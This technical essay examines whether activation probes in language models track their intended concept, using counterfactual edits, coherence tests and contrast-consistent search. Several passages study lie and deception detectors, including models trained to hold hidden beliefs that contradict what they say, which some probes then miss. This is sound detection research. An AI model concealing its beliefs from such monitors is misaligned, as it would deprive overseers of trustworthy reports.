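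For example, suppose an activation has two entries, c for the concept and m for a correlate. The positive examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The clean probe s = c classifies all four correctly, and the nearest examples are at distance 1 from its boundary. The mixed probe s = (c + m)/√2 also classifies all four correctly, but its nearest examples are at distance 1.41. Training for the widest margin therefore produces the mixed probe. Changing only the correlate in the first example, from (1, 1) to (1, −1), lowers the mixed probe's score from 1.41 to 0, which is on the boundary.

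In these four examples, the correlate agrees with the label only half the time, so it does not predict the label on its own. But Kumar and colleagues' result only requires the correlate to agree with the label among the hardest examples, those nearest the clean probe's boundary. Balancing the training set therefore does not guarantee that the probe will not use the correlate.

Balancing the training data helps a great deal in practice. When Klein trained probes on data with no correlation between target and nuisance, the CF_N of near-best probes stayed within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both kinds of product-review edit. The restaurant reviews were again the exception, at 0.02 to 0.28 for Qwen. Opposite shifts cancel in these averages, and individual restaurant scores still moved by a median of 0.25 of the gap.

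Klein attributes some of what remains to geometry. If an edit to the food opinion moves the activation by a vector v, the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by w·v, which is zero only when w and v are perpendicular. In the restaurant reviews, the directions for good service and good food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. A probe built by subtracting class means picks up that overlap no matter how well balanced the data are. Logistic probes picked up much less of it.

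### Erasing the nuisance, or choosing a better probe

If the nuisance has a direction, one can try to delete it. Within each target class, Klein took the difference between the average activations with and without the nuisance. Klein then projected these differences out of the activations and trained a logistic probe on the result. For gender in the biographies, this cut CF_N from 0.22 to 0.07 in Qwen with no meaningful loss of AUROC. For food, it cut CF_N from 0.83 to 0.34, which is still high.

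Computing the direction within each class matters because a probe trained on the nuisance can also pick up the target, just as a target probe can pick up the nuisance. An older method repeatedly trains a nuisance probe and deletes its direction, which can remove part of the target too. Kumar and colleagues tried this method on a classifier that detects contradictions between sentences, which they had trained not to use negation words. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data, repeatedly deleting "negation" reduced the classifier to guessing.

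Even a direction that cleanly captures a spurious feature may be only one of several that encode it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares projection, which deletes one such direction, with retraining the probe on images edited to change the spurious feature but not the label. In one test on hair colour in celebrity pictures, the paper reports an improvement score of 22.6 for projection and 70.6 for retraining. The paper's explanation is that the network stores the spurious feature redundantly, so deleting one direction leaves copies that the probe can still read.

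An easier remedy is to choose more carefully among existing probes. Klein ranked them by their AUROC on conflict cases only, where the target and nuisance don't follow their usual pairing, such as female surgeons and male nurses. This requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. The table gives the average CF_N of the probe that each rule selected for Qwen, again with 90% agreement in training.

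| Nuisance | Highest ordinary AUROC | Highest AUROC on conflict cases | The same, with erased probes as candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| First person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Choosing probes for selectivity instead of accuracy lowered ordinary AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. So in these settings, the usual practice of picking the most accurate probe gains almost no AUROC and loses a good deal of selectivity for the target.

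Kumar and colleagues had proposed a related measure, the spuriousness score. They divide a classifier's accuracy on the conflict cases by that of a clean classifier, which is trained on data where the nuisance never varies. The score is how far this ratio is from 1, so accuracies of 60% and 90% give a score of 0.33. On synthetic text, where they could also edit the nuisance directly, the two measures had a correlation of 0.83.

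Testing a probe on conflict cases is still only a proxy for editing the correlates. The score T + 0.5N ranks conflict cases perfectly even though it depends on the nuisance N. Klein notes that the score −N, which ignores the concept T, also ranks them perfectly.

### Why new data is a different test

Researchers usually check a probe's generality by running it on data from another source. This can show that the probe relies on a correlate of the concept, but only if the correlation happens not to hold in the new data.

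The role-play study by von Klinski and colleagues shows that a good result can be misleading. They tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception on new data, in which the true answers came from models acting as assistants and the false ones from the same models in character. Most of the probes scored an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B. But every true answer followed one kind of system prompt, the standing instruction that sets the model's role, and every false answer followed another. When they placed both answers after the same character's prompt, the AUROC of a probe that works by asking the model "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, which means it ranked true answers below false ones more often than not.

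A low score on new data is just as hard to interpret, because several things change at once. In the shared-prompt version, the model also assigns the true answer a lower probability, and that answer breaks the instruction to stay in character. To find out which of these factors mattered, von Klinski and colleagues built separate data sets, each of which puts truth in conflict with one factor. In the obedience set, the model gets a sum such as 7 + 6 and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4. The exception scored 0.956, but it had scored 0.196 on the ordinary role-play answers, so it looks more like a probe for disobedience than for truth.

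Their remedy was to add training questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. These questions separate truth from both obedience and likelihood. The resulting probe scored 1.000 on all three of the special data sets, which they acknowledge is unsurprising because they designed its training with those confounders in mind. Its score of 0.976 on the shared-prompt role-play answers is more impressive.

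### Edits that change too much

The method requires edits that change only one thing, which writers rarely manage with opinions. Both judges accepted 93% of the gender edits but only 41% of the restaurant edits, even though people had written the restaurant edits. The CF_N of near-best Qwen probes ranged from 0.61 to 1.15 on all the restaurant edits and from 0.46 to 0.89 on the accepted ones, so some of the apparent dependence on food came from edits that had also changed something else.

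An accepted edit can still be wrong. Klein checked the judges against human labels for the restaurant reviews and found that 94% of accepted pairs were correct, compared with 83% before filtering. There were no human labels for negation. Two other language models read a sample of the accepted edits, and one rated 12% of them wrong and the other 22%. Often the edit had replaced a strong word with a weak one, such as "one-of-a-kind" with "not ordinary", and a perfect sentiment probe should respond to that change in strength. Klein's comparison of probes is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because all the probes were tested on the same edits and their ranking hardly depended on the filter.

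For some nuisances, nobody knows what to edit. For example, Kumar and colleagues studied tweets with the author's gender as the nuisance, and changing any particular word would not turn a man's tweet into the version a woman would have written.

### Nuisances that nobody named

A probe can pass every test on the list and still depend on something the tests don't cover. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly against likelihood, obedience and the character's private beliefs, but only 0.171 on the shared-prompt role-play answers. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are more confounders to find.

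Software can add to the list. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to read training texts and propose surface patterns that recur but aren't necessary for the task, along with a small program to detect each one. It then uses edits to test whether a classifier relies on these patterns. Rane and colleagues divide the variance of a layer's activations among the listed concepts and report how much is left over. A large remainder may mean that the network has learned something the list omits, but it may also mean that a listed concept is present in a form that a linear method misses. Neither approach can show that a list is complete, and if the concept has no agreed definition, it is unclear even what counts as a nuisance.

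### Correlates that cannot come apart

Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two concepts that always coincide in the data unless it makes further assumptions, but that in theory a couple of examples where the concepts differ can be enough. The remedy is to find or write such examples.

For some concepts, there may be few examples where the correlate changes and the concept stays the same. Klein tried a fifth setting, with toxic comments as the target and the mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance, and swapped the group names. The judges accepted only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other. If a comment says that a baker discriminated against a gay couple, replacing "gay" with "straight" changes the allegation and possibly whether the comment is toxic. Negation is similarly related to sentiment, because "not good" and "bad" express slightly different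 opinions. In these cases the nuisance is partly a component of the target, and how much a good score should respond to it is a matter of judgement.

In the extreme case, two properties can be impossible to separate. In plane geometry, a triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles. No edit to a triangle could change one property and keep the other, so the requirement that the score stay the same when only the correlate changes cannot be tested. A probe that scored every such triangle 1 and every other triangle 0 could equally well be called a probe for equal sides or a probe for equal angles.

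## Defining a concept by the logical relations it obeys

A logical test checks whether a probe's scores satisfy relations that the concept must satisfy, called background axioms. For truth, one axiom is that a sentence is true exactly when its negation is false. Coherence is the extent to which the scores satisfy the axioms. The test can expose a probe that tracks a correlate of the concept, even if researchers never listed that correlate. For example, a "truth probe" that follows the layout of the prompt will give a sentence and its negation similar scores if both have the same layout, which violates the negation axiom.

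### Meaning from a theory

The underlying idea comes from philosophy, where it is known as the Ramsey–Lewis method. Frank Ramsey described its first steps in the 1920s, and David Lewis turned it into an account of definition around 1970. The method starts with a theory that uses some new terms alongside familiar ones. One writes the theory as a single sentence and replaces each new term with a variable. The new terms then name whatever things make the sentence true, provided that only one set of things does. Axioms that single out one interpretation in this way are an implicit definition.

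Hänni's *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* (2023) illustrates the method with a toy theory in which electrons have charge, charged things tickle people, and electrons cause lightning. Replacing "electron" with x and "charge" with y gives "x's have y, things with y tickle people, and x's cause lightning." "Electron" and "charge" then mean whatever x and y make these claims true, or as nearly true as possible.

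Hänni sees two difficulties. It is unclear what x and y may range over, and some contrived choice will probably satisfy almost any theory. Hänni suggests considering only the features that a trained network has learned. That gives a definite set to search, and learned features are more likely to be natural because the network acquired them by doing something useful.

In this framework, a feature is a function of the input that one can compute in a simple way from the activations, such as a linear probe's score. A concept is also a function of the input, and its value is the correct one, for example 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. The researcher lists relations among the concept's values on related inputs and turns each relation into a penalty that is lowest when the relation holds. The total loss is a weighted sum of the penalties:

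L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

The last step is to search for a feature that makes L small. Since nobody has a complete list of a network's features, the search in practice covers every direction in a layer, including many that aren't features the network uses.

Ordinary supervised probing is a special case in which each labelled example adds a relation requiring the feature's value on that input to equal the label. A thousand labels amount to a thousand relations, whereas the negation rule is a single relation that applies to any sentence. Hänni therefore thinks that a concept must be very natural for the network if a few relations are enough to locate it. The search may fail if there are too many relations, because the network's version of the concept may violate some of them, but with too few it may find something other than the concept.

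### Contrast-consistent search

The framework generalises contrast-consistent search, a method introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). The method aims to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true, without using labels or relying on the model's outputs. It begins by answering each yes-no question both ways. "Are cats mammals?" becomes a contrast pair of x+, which ends in "Yes", and x−, which ends in "No". One of the two is true, but the method uses no information about which.

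Burns and colleagues then run both texts through the model and normalise the activations. They subtract the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". This removes the average effect of the final word. Without this step, a probe that read only the last word could score every x+ as 1 and every x− as 0, and so obey the negation rule perfectly.

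They then fit a linear probe, with a logistic function to turn its score into a probability p, by minimising the average over all pairs of

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the first term is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 and the second is 0.3² = 0.09, so the loss is 0.13.

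| p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show why the method needs both terms. A probe that always returned 0.5 would satisfy the first, and one that always returned 0 would satisfy the second.

To answer a question, the method averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which gives (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8 for the first row. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because a pair scored 0.1 and 0.9 has the same loss as one scored 0.9 and 0.1. Burns and colleagues point out that conjunctions could identify the true end. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them is false, so their conjunction is also false, and the group containing it must be the false one. In their experiments, they used whichever assignment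 gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

Averaged over ten data sets and five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a supervised probe reached 83.7%. Using the negation rule and a confidence requirement, the method achieved nearly two thirds of the supervised probe's margin over chance.

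Burns and colleagues also put several absurd answers before the questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The effect was similar when the added answers were correct, so the model may have done worse just because the prompt was unusual, rather than because it was imitating falsehoods while the probe still tracked the truth.

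Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the probe's outputs are not the model's degrees of confidence. Training pushes the probe's scores toward 0 and 1 however unsure the model is. For example, moving a pair's scores from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts the loss from 0.16 to 0.0001.

### Beyond negation

Truth satisfies many other relations. If P is true and "if P then Q" is true, Q must be true as well, a rule that logicians call modus ponens. Hänni restates it as the requirement that P, "if P then Q" and "not Q" are never all true, and proposes the equation

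min(t(P), t(if P then Q), 1 − t(Q)) = 0

where t is the probe's score. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give a minimum of 0.7, which is a serious violation. Raising the score of Q to 0.95 lowers it to 0.05. The equation suits scores near 0 or 1 better than those in between. Scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 give a minimum of 0.5, although they are perfectly acceptable as probabilities if "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q". Hänni admits to having no principled choice of penalty for such cases unless the scores are probabilities.

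Probability theory supplies the relations. "It will rain and be cold" cannot be more probable than "it will rain", because every case of the first is a case of the second. If a probe scores the conjunction at 0.6 and the single claim at 0.4, those scores cannot both be correct probabilities, whatever the weather turns out to be.

Preferences have axioms too. Somebody who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer an even chance of tea or water to an even chance of coffee or water. Hänni imagines a feature f that takes two options and returns a number from −1, if the first is better, to 1, if the second is. The penalty for this axiom is minus the product of f on the plain pair and f on the mixed pair. Values of −0.8 and −0.5 agree and give −0.4, while −0.8 and 0.5 disagree and give +0.4. (Expected winnings would satisfy the same relations, so the search might find those instead.)

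In a network trained to simulate physics, one could look for a feature that represents a conserved quantity such as energy. The feature should have the same value before and after each time step but vary between randomly chosen states, since otherwise a constant would qualify. These were only proposals when Hänni published them.

### Supplying an ontology

Researchers can also give probes background knowledge about many concepts at once in the form of an ontology, which is a formal list of classes and the relations between them. One way to do this is with logic tensor networks, which represent each class as a function that returns a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and translate logical words into arithmetic on those degrees. One common formula for "if A then B" is 1 − a(1 − b), where a and b are the degrees of truth of A and B, and "every" becomes a kind of average over examples. If probes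 on a frozen network serve as these functions, training can adjust them to fit the available labels and to make the ontology's axioms as true as possible.

The biographies of surgeons and nurses show how this could help. If a "surgeon probe" responds to men and a "nurse probe" to women, the two would satisfy the axiom that no surgeon is a nurse. A third probe, for medical workers, makes it possible to test a second axiom, that every surgeon is a medical worker. If the surgeon probe returns 0.9 and the medical probe 0.1 on the biography of a male lawyer, the second axiom's degree of truth is only 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19. This low value reveals an error without a label for the lawyer or any suspicion about gender, but it doesn't determine which of the two probes is at fault. A test set containing only surgeons and nurses would not have revealed the problem.

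### Where nobody knows the answer

The main advantage of coherence is that one can test it without an answer key. Supervised probes learn from statements that people can label with confidence, but the interesting uses are often on statements that they can't. One of Levinstein and Herrmann's examples is the claim that a minimum wage of $15 an hour would increase unemployment. Suppose a probe gives this claim 0.8 and its negation 0.7. Let t be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Then

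|p(x) − t| + |p(not x) − (1 − t)| ≥ |p(x) + p(not x) − 1|

so the two errors add up to at least 0.5, whatever economists eventually find. The guarantee works in one direction only. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 are perfectly coherent, and their total error is 0.2 if the claim is true and 1.8 if it is false.

Researchers already use this kind of check on model outputs. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), a study of simulated opinions, notes that the check is valuable where the truth is hard to establish. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether seven leading models obey the law of total probability. For example, if the chance of rain is 0.3, and the chance of a late train is 0.8 in rain and 0.1 otherwise, the overall chance of a late train must be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The models differed about 4.5-fold in how well they obeyed the law. Persistent incoherence on an item was a sign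 that the answer was wrong, so incoherence can help locate errors in practice, at least in stated probabilities.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two possible explanations for an incoherent set of scores. Either the model's underlying beliefs break the axioms, or the measurement method distorts those beliefs. The second explanation is always a serious possibility with a probe.

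### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann applied the simplest logical test, negation, to an existing kind of truth probe. They trained the probes, which are small neural networks with several layers, on late-layer activations of Meta's LLaMA 30b, using true and false statements about cities, animals, inventions and other subjects. The probes did well on subjects left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true.

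| Subject | Affirmative statements | Negations | Negations, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Accuracy remained poor after further training on all the affirmative statements, including those whose negations were in the test, and on negations from the other subject.

A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each negation the same score as the original sentence. Since negation reverses the correct answers, an accuracy of 82% would become 18%. The actual accuracy of about 40% for scientific facts suggests that the probes responded to "not", but far too little. A coherence test could have detected this without labels, because the scores of a sentence and its negation would often fail to add up to 1.

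Later work is more encouraging. Marks and Tegmark (2024) reported that truth directions carried over between topics and sentence structures in data that included negated statements and conjunctions. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the earlier failure was due more to the model than to the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the more capable models, simple and complex probes did about equally well. Probes for Llama-3.1-8B also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well to "or" on some topics. But Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe barely better than chance would have passed.

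The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, its AUROC between layers 4 and 10 was close to 0, meaning it almost always ranked false ones above true ones. One would expect this from a probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negated sentences well. Early layers cannot explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, however, because they probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. If Bao and colleagues are right about capability, that model's age is a more likely explanation.

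Poulis and colleagues also found that, even with better layers, truth directions were reliable mainly on statements that require recalling facts, and transferred less well to statements that require a few steps of counting or arithmetic.

A probe can transfer well to negations without being coherent. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to every true sentence and 0.6 to every false one, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Its AUROC is 1 on both affirmative and negated sentences. Yet the scores of a sentence and its negation always sum to 1.5 rather than 1, so they are incoherent as probabilities. A test of coherence has to compare each sentence's score with the score of its negation.

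### Premises that should and should not matter

Sentences also have logical relations to the text before them. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) probed models on a hypothesis, such as "In New York, days are shortest in December", with and without a premise before it. One relevant premise is that December falls during New York's winter. They presented such premises as correct or incorrect, and also tested unrelated premises and premises made of random letters.

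They measure four kinds of error, each as a multiple of the effect of affirming the relevant premise. The first is the effect of an unrelated premise. If the relevant premise raises the score from 0.5 to 0.7 and an unrelated one raises it to 0.6, the error is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The second is the effect of random letters used as a premise, calculated the same way. The third occurs when denying the relevant premise moves the score in the same direction as affirming it. The fourth is any difference between the scores after affirming and denying that premise. A model that treats the text as true should avoid the third error, and one that evaluates the premise independently of the text should avoid the fourth, so no probe should be expected to avoid both.

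For probes trained without premises, the errors for random letters and unrelated premises were often close to 1, meaning that such text moved the score about as much as relevant information did. One logistic probe on Llama-2-7B was tested on school science questions. Hypotheses that followed from their premises scored an average of 0.50 on their own, 0.75 after the premise was affirmed, and 0.61 after the text called the same premise incorrect. Training on examples with premises reduced that probe's error from 0.89 to 0.43 for random letters and from 0.85 to 0.56 for unrelated premises.

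Schouten and colleagues conclude that current truth probes do not justify saying that a model has beliefs. The probes may cause some of the errors, but irrelevant text is also known to make language models answer questions less accurately, so a perfect probe might show some of the same errors. Coherence is also only one of four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed for attributing beliefs to a model.

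### Almost coherent

In the largest recent test, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found that exact coherence hardly ever occurs and that approximate coherence is common. They probed 12 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Their probes divide the probability among "true", "false" and "neither", with "neither" for statements about invented things. They also probed conditionals such as "Given x, P". In the logic they adopt, this conditional is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise has the same status as P. It can therefore be true only if P is true, so coherence requires that its probability of being true not exceed that of P. The test checks this inequality and three others.

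At most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four in any combination of model and subject. This standard is strict, since an excess of 0.001 counts as a failure, so Dies and colleagues also calculated how far the probabilities would have to move to become coherent. The median across models was 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings.

These distances are small, but they are weaker evidence about the models than they seem. The probe for conditionals was trained on labels that follow the same logic, so any probe that had learned its task well would come close to coherence. A cruder probe, built from differences between class averages, was less coherent on the same models, so some of the incoherence must come from the probe.

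Dies and colleagues also show that relations between scores carry information that a single score lacks. They condition a belief on each of the other statements that the model does not reject, one at a time, and measure the belief's stability as the share of these statements for which its probability stays above a threshold. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more than more stable beliefs of similar probability when a user challenged the model, but the uncertainty interval excluded zero in that direction in only 11.

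### When coherence is the training target

Methods such as contrast-consistent search use the axioms to find the probe, so the probe's coherence on its training examples is not independent evidence. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) used this kind of training. They asked Gemma-2-9b about dice, such as the chance of rolling a 5 and the chance of rolling anything else. They then trained a network to compress each activation into a few numbers and rebuild it, without using the true probabilities. They required that flipping the sign of the first number, z, produce the activation for the opposite question. The logistic function turns z into a probability, so a z of 1.1 means 0.75 and a z of −1.1 means 0.25.

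On new dice questions, the sum of the recovered probabilities for opposite events differed from 1 by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.14 for the model's stated probabilities. The recovered probabilities were more coherent but not more accurate. Both sets had a correlation of 0.73 with the true probabilities, and the mean squared error was 0.10 for the recovered ones and 0.09 for the stated ones.

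Zhu and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the true probabilities. Its probabilities missed a total of 1 by only 0.0006 on the training questions but by 0.85 on new ones, where the largest possible error is 1. Gemma's activations have slightly more entries than there were training questions, so the probe could fit every answer without learning anything general. Because correct answers are always coherent, memorising them produces coherence. A meaningful test needs sentences the probe has not seen, and preferably axioms that were not used to train it.

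A probe can obey even the intended axiom by tracking the wrong feature. Levinstein and Herrmann applied contrast-consistent search to LLaMA 30b, pairing plain statements with their negations. The loss fell as low as 0.003, but accuracy ranged from 50%, the lowest possible value, to 57%. In the layer with the lowest loss, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, so it had learned to detect negation.

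Normalisation was supposed to prevent this. Subtracting each group's mean gives both groups the same average score under a linear probe, before the logistic function. Levinstein and Herrmann also divided by each group's standard deviation. But the probes behind these figures had a hidden layer, so they could exploit differences that survive both steps, such as correlations between entries of the activation. Other designs gave similar results. Better normalisation might not be enough either. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that removing the most prominent difference within the pairs may leave something other than knowledge as the next most prominent. The rule also doesn't determine which statement in a pair is true. Scores of 0.99 for "The earth orbits the sun" and 0.01 for its negation satisfy it almost perfectly, but so do the same scores for "The sun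 orbits the earth" and its negation.

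## Why logical relations can fit more than one concept

Logic restricts how the truth values of sentences can combine, but it rarely settles whether a particular sentence is true. For example, "Paris is in France", "Whales are fish" and "Gold is denser than lead" are unrelated, so each could be true or false whatever the other two are, and all 2³ = 8 assignments of truth values are coherent. The actual assignment is true, false, true, but logic alone gives no reason to prefer it to false, true, false.

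Testing compound sentences doesn't help to choose among the eight truth assignments. Once the basic sentences have truth values, the axioms for "not", "and" and "or" fix the value of every compound, such as "Paris is in France and whales are not fish". Each of the eight assignments can be extended to all the compounds this way without violating any axiom. A probe that assigned false, true, false to the basic sentences could therefore pass a coherence test on any number of compounds.

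Extra axioms rule out some assignments, but only up to a point. Counting logically equivalent compounds as the same sentence, there are 2⁸ = 256 compounds, one for each set of the eight assignments that could make a compound true. They form 128 pairs of a sentence and its negation. The negation rule requires exactly one sentence in each pair to be true but doesn't determine which, so it allows 2¹²⁸ assignments, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Adding the rule for "and" leaves only the original eight. Background knowledge can sometimes remove a few more. If "Whales are animals" replaces the sentence about gold, the axiom that all fish are animals rules out the two assignments on which whales are fish but not animals.

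The general argument has three premises:

1. A coherence test compares a probe's scores only with one another, not with the world.
2. A set of true-or-false scores passes if the sentences could all have had those truth values together.
3. Nearly every interesting set of sentences could have had more than one combination of truth values.

So a probe can pass and still be wrong about the world. Allowing scores between 0 and 1 adds more ways to pass, because any weighted average of the eight assignments is a coherent set of probabilities.

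Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency alone cannot identify truth. "True in the world of a certain novel" obeys the same rules as truth if the novel's world settles every question. A real novel may not settle whether the hero has a sister, and then neither "the hero has a sister" nor its negation is true in it. "Believed by most Westerners" obeys the negation rule if everybody has an opinion, but it can break the rule for "and". Suppose a third of people believe both A and B, a third believe only A, and a third believe only B. Then two thirds believe A and two thirds believe B, but only one third believe "A and B". Testing conjunctions could reveal that a probe tracks majority opinion on such questions, but not on questions where majority opinion is consistent. It also could not distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for the beliefs of one consistent person.

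### What has to be added to coherence

An implicit definition would exclude these rivals, because only one interpretation of the new term can satisfy it. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Beth definability theorem* gives the ordering of the real numbers as an example, where "≤" is the new term and addition and multiplication are already known. The axioms require every square to be at least zero and every positive number to have a square root. A number is therefore at least zero exactly when it is a square, so only one ordering is possible.

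This also yields an explicit definition of ≤ that uses only the familiar terms: x ≤ y means that y = x + z² for some real number z. For example, 3 ≤ 7 because 7 = 3 + 2², but 7 ≤ 3 is false because no real number has a square of −4.

Beth's theorem, which the Dutch logician Evert Beth published in 1953, states that this always happens in first-order logic, where "every" and "some" range over objects but not over properties of objects. Suppose that any two interpretations that satisfy the axioms and agree on all the other terms must also agree on the new term P. Then the axioms imply a statement of the form

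for every x, P(x) if and only if φ(x)

where the formula φ does not contain P. The converse is obvious, since an explicit definition leaves no choice about what P applies to. To show that axioms do not define a term, one therefore needs only two interpretations that satisfy them and differ on that term alone.

Beth's theorem is about formal theories, but we can apply it to the axioms in a coherence test. Let the familiar terms describe the sentences' grammar, such as which sentence is the negation of which, and let "true" be the new term. The eight assignments agree on the grammar but differ on "true", so the axioms do not define it. Suppose we add a list of known facts about the basic sentences. Each fact halves the number of remaining assignments, from eight to four to two to one. This also fixes truth for the compounds. If we limit their length, an explicit definition is easy to write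 out. For example, a conjunction of two basic sentences is true exactly when both are on the list of known truths.

Beth's theorem fails if only finite interpretations are allowed, and any real test set is finite. For example, a chain of sentences might start with a known truth, with each later sentence negating the one before. In any finite chain, the axioms then make the sentences alternate between true and false. But no single first-order formula that mentions only the order of the sentences picks out the true ones in finite chains of all lengths, although a list of the true sentences is enough for any particular chain. So axioms and known facts can completely determine what a probe should output even when no general formula does.

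Hänni compares adding labelled examples such as "2 + 2 = 4" to supplementing a coherence theory of truth, on which true claims fit together, with a correspondence theory, on which they match the world. By the count, logic alone requires enough of these examples to settle every independent sentence. Labelling sentences about a hundred capital cities therefore has no logical bearing on whether a higher minimum wage increases unemployment. A linear probe trained on the capitals will still give the wage claim a score, because its weights can be applied to any activation. Whether that score tracks truth depends on how the network happens to represent the two subjects.

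Experience with lie detectors suggests caution about relying on this. Cooney (2026, *Did you lie?*) tested four detectors, two of them probes on activations. Across 31 models, all four got better at detecting prompted lies as the models became more capable. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. On these models, the two probes and a detector that used output probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, still did well, partly because Cooney had used such reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

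### Arbitrary features with a perfect loss

Contrast-consistent search uses no labels. It looks for a probe whose outputs are confident and follow the negation rule. Burns and colleagues justified the method by arguing that few other features of a language model are likely to have truth's consistency properties. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the method's loss does not support this argument.

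Their first theorem takes any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be 1 for questions that begin with "What" and 0 for all others. For each question q, let the probe score the "Yes" text as p(x+) = h(q) and the "No" text as p(x−) = 1 − h(q). The two terms of the loss are then

[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0

min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0

The second term is zero because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss. Its answer to each question is the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which equals h(q). The probe satisfies the negation rule perfectly, but it sorts questions by their first word.

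A further theorem shows that, for any existing probe and any desired set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss. Wherever the existing probe's answer differs from the desired one, the new probe replaces both scores p with 1 − p. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.1 and 0.7, which changes the answer from 0.8 to 0.2. The first term of the loss stays at 0.04. The second term changes from 0.09 to 0.01 under the original formula, which slightly favours low scores. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). This is 0.01 in both cases, so the total stays at 0.05.

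Both constructions use exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two things holds. In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of questions about film reviews. Each question had one version with the answer "positive" and one with "negative", and both versions ended in the same random word. A probe can obey the negation rule and still sort the questions by that word if it scores a text 1 when exactly one of "Shed" and "negative" appears in it:

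| Random word | Score with "positive" | Score with "negative" | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. A linear probe could not compute the table from one entry for "Shed" and another for "negative", because the linear scores of the two texts that should get 1 would always add up to the same total as those of the two that should get 0. It would need a further entry that already combined the two words. The method's normalisation would not remove such an entry, because its average is the same for the "positive" and "negative" texts. One explanation of the results, given in the online discussion of a post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues about the paper, was that language models do encode such combinations, perhaps because later layers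 can then easily compute any function of the two words.

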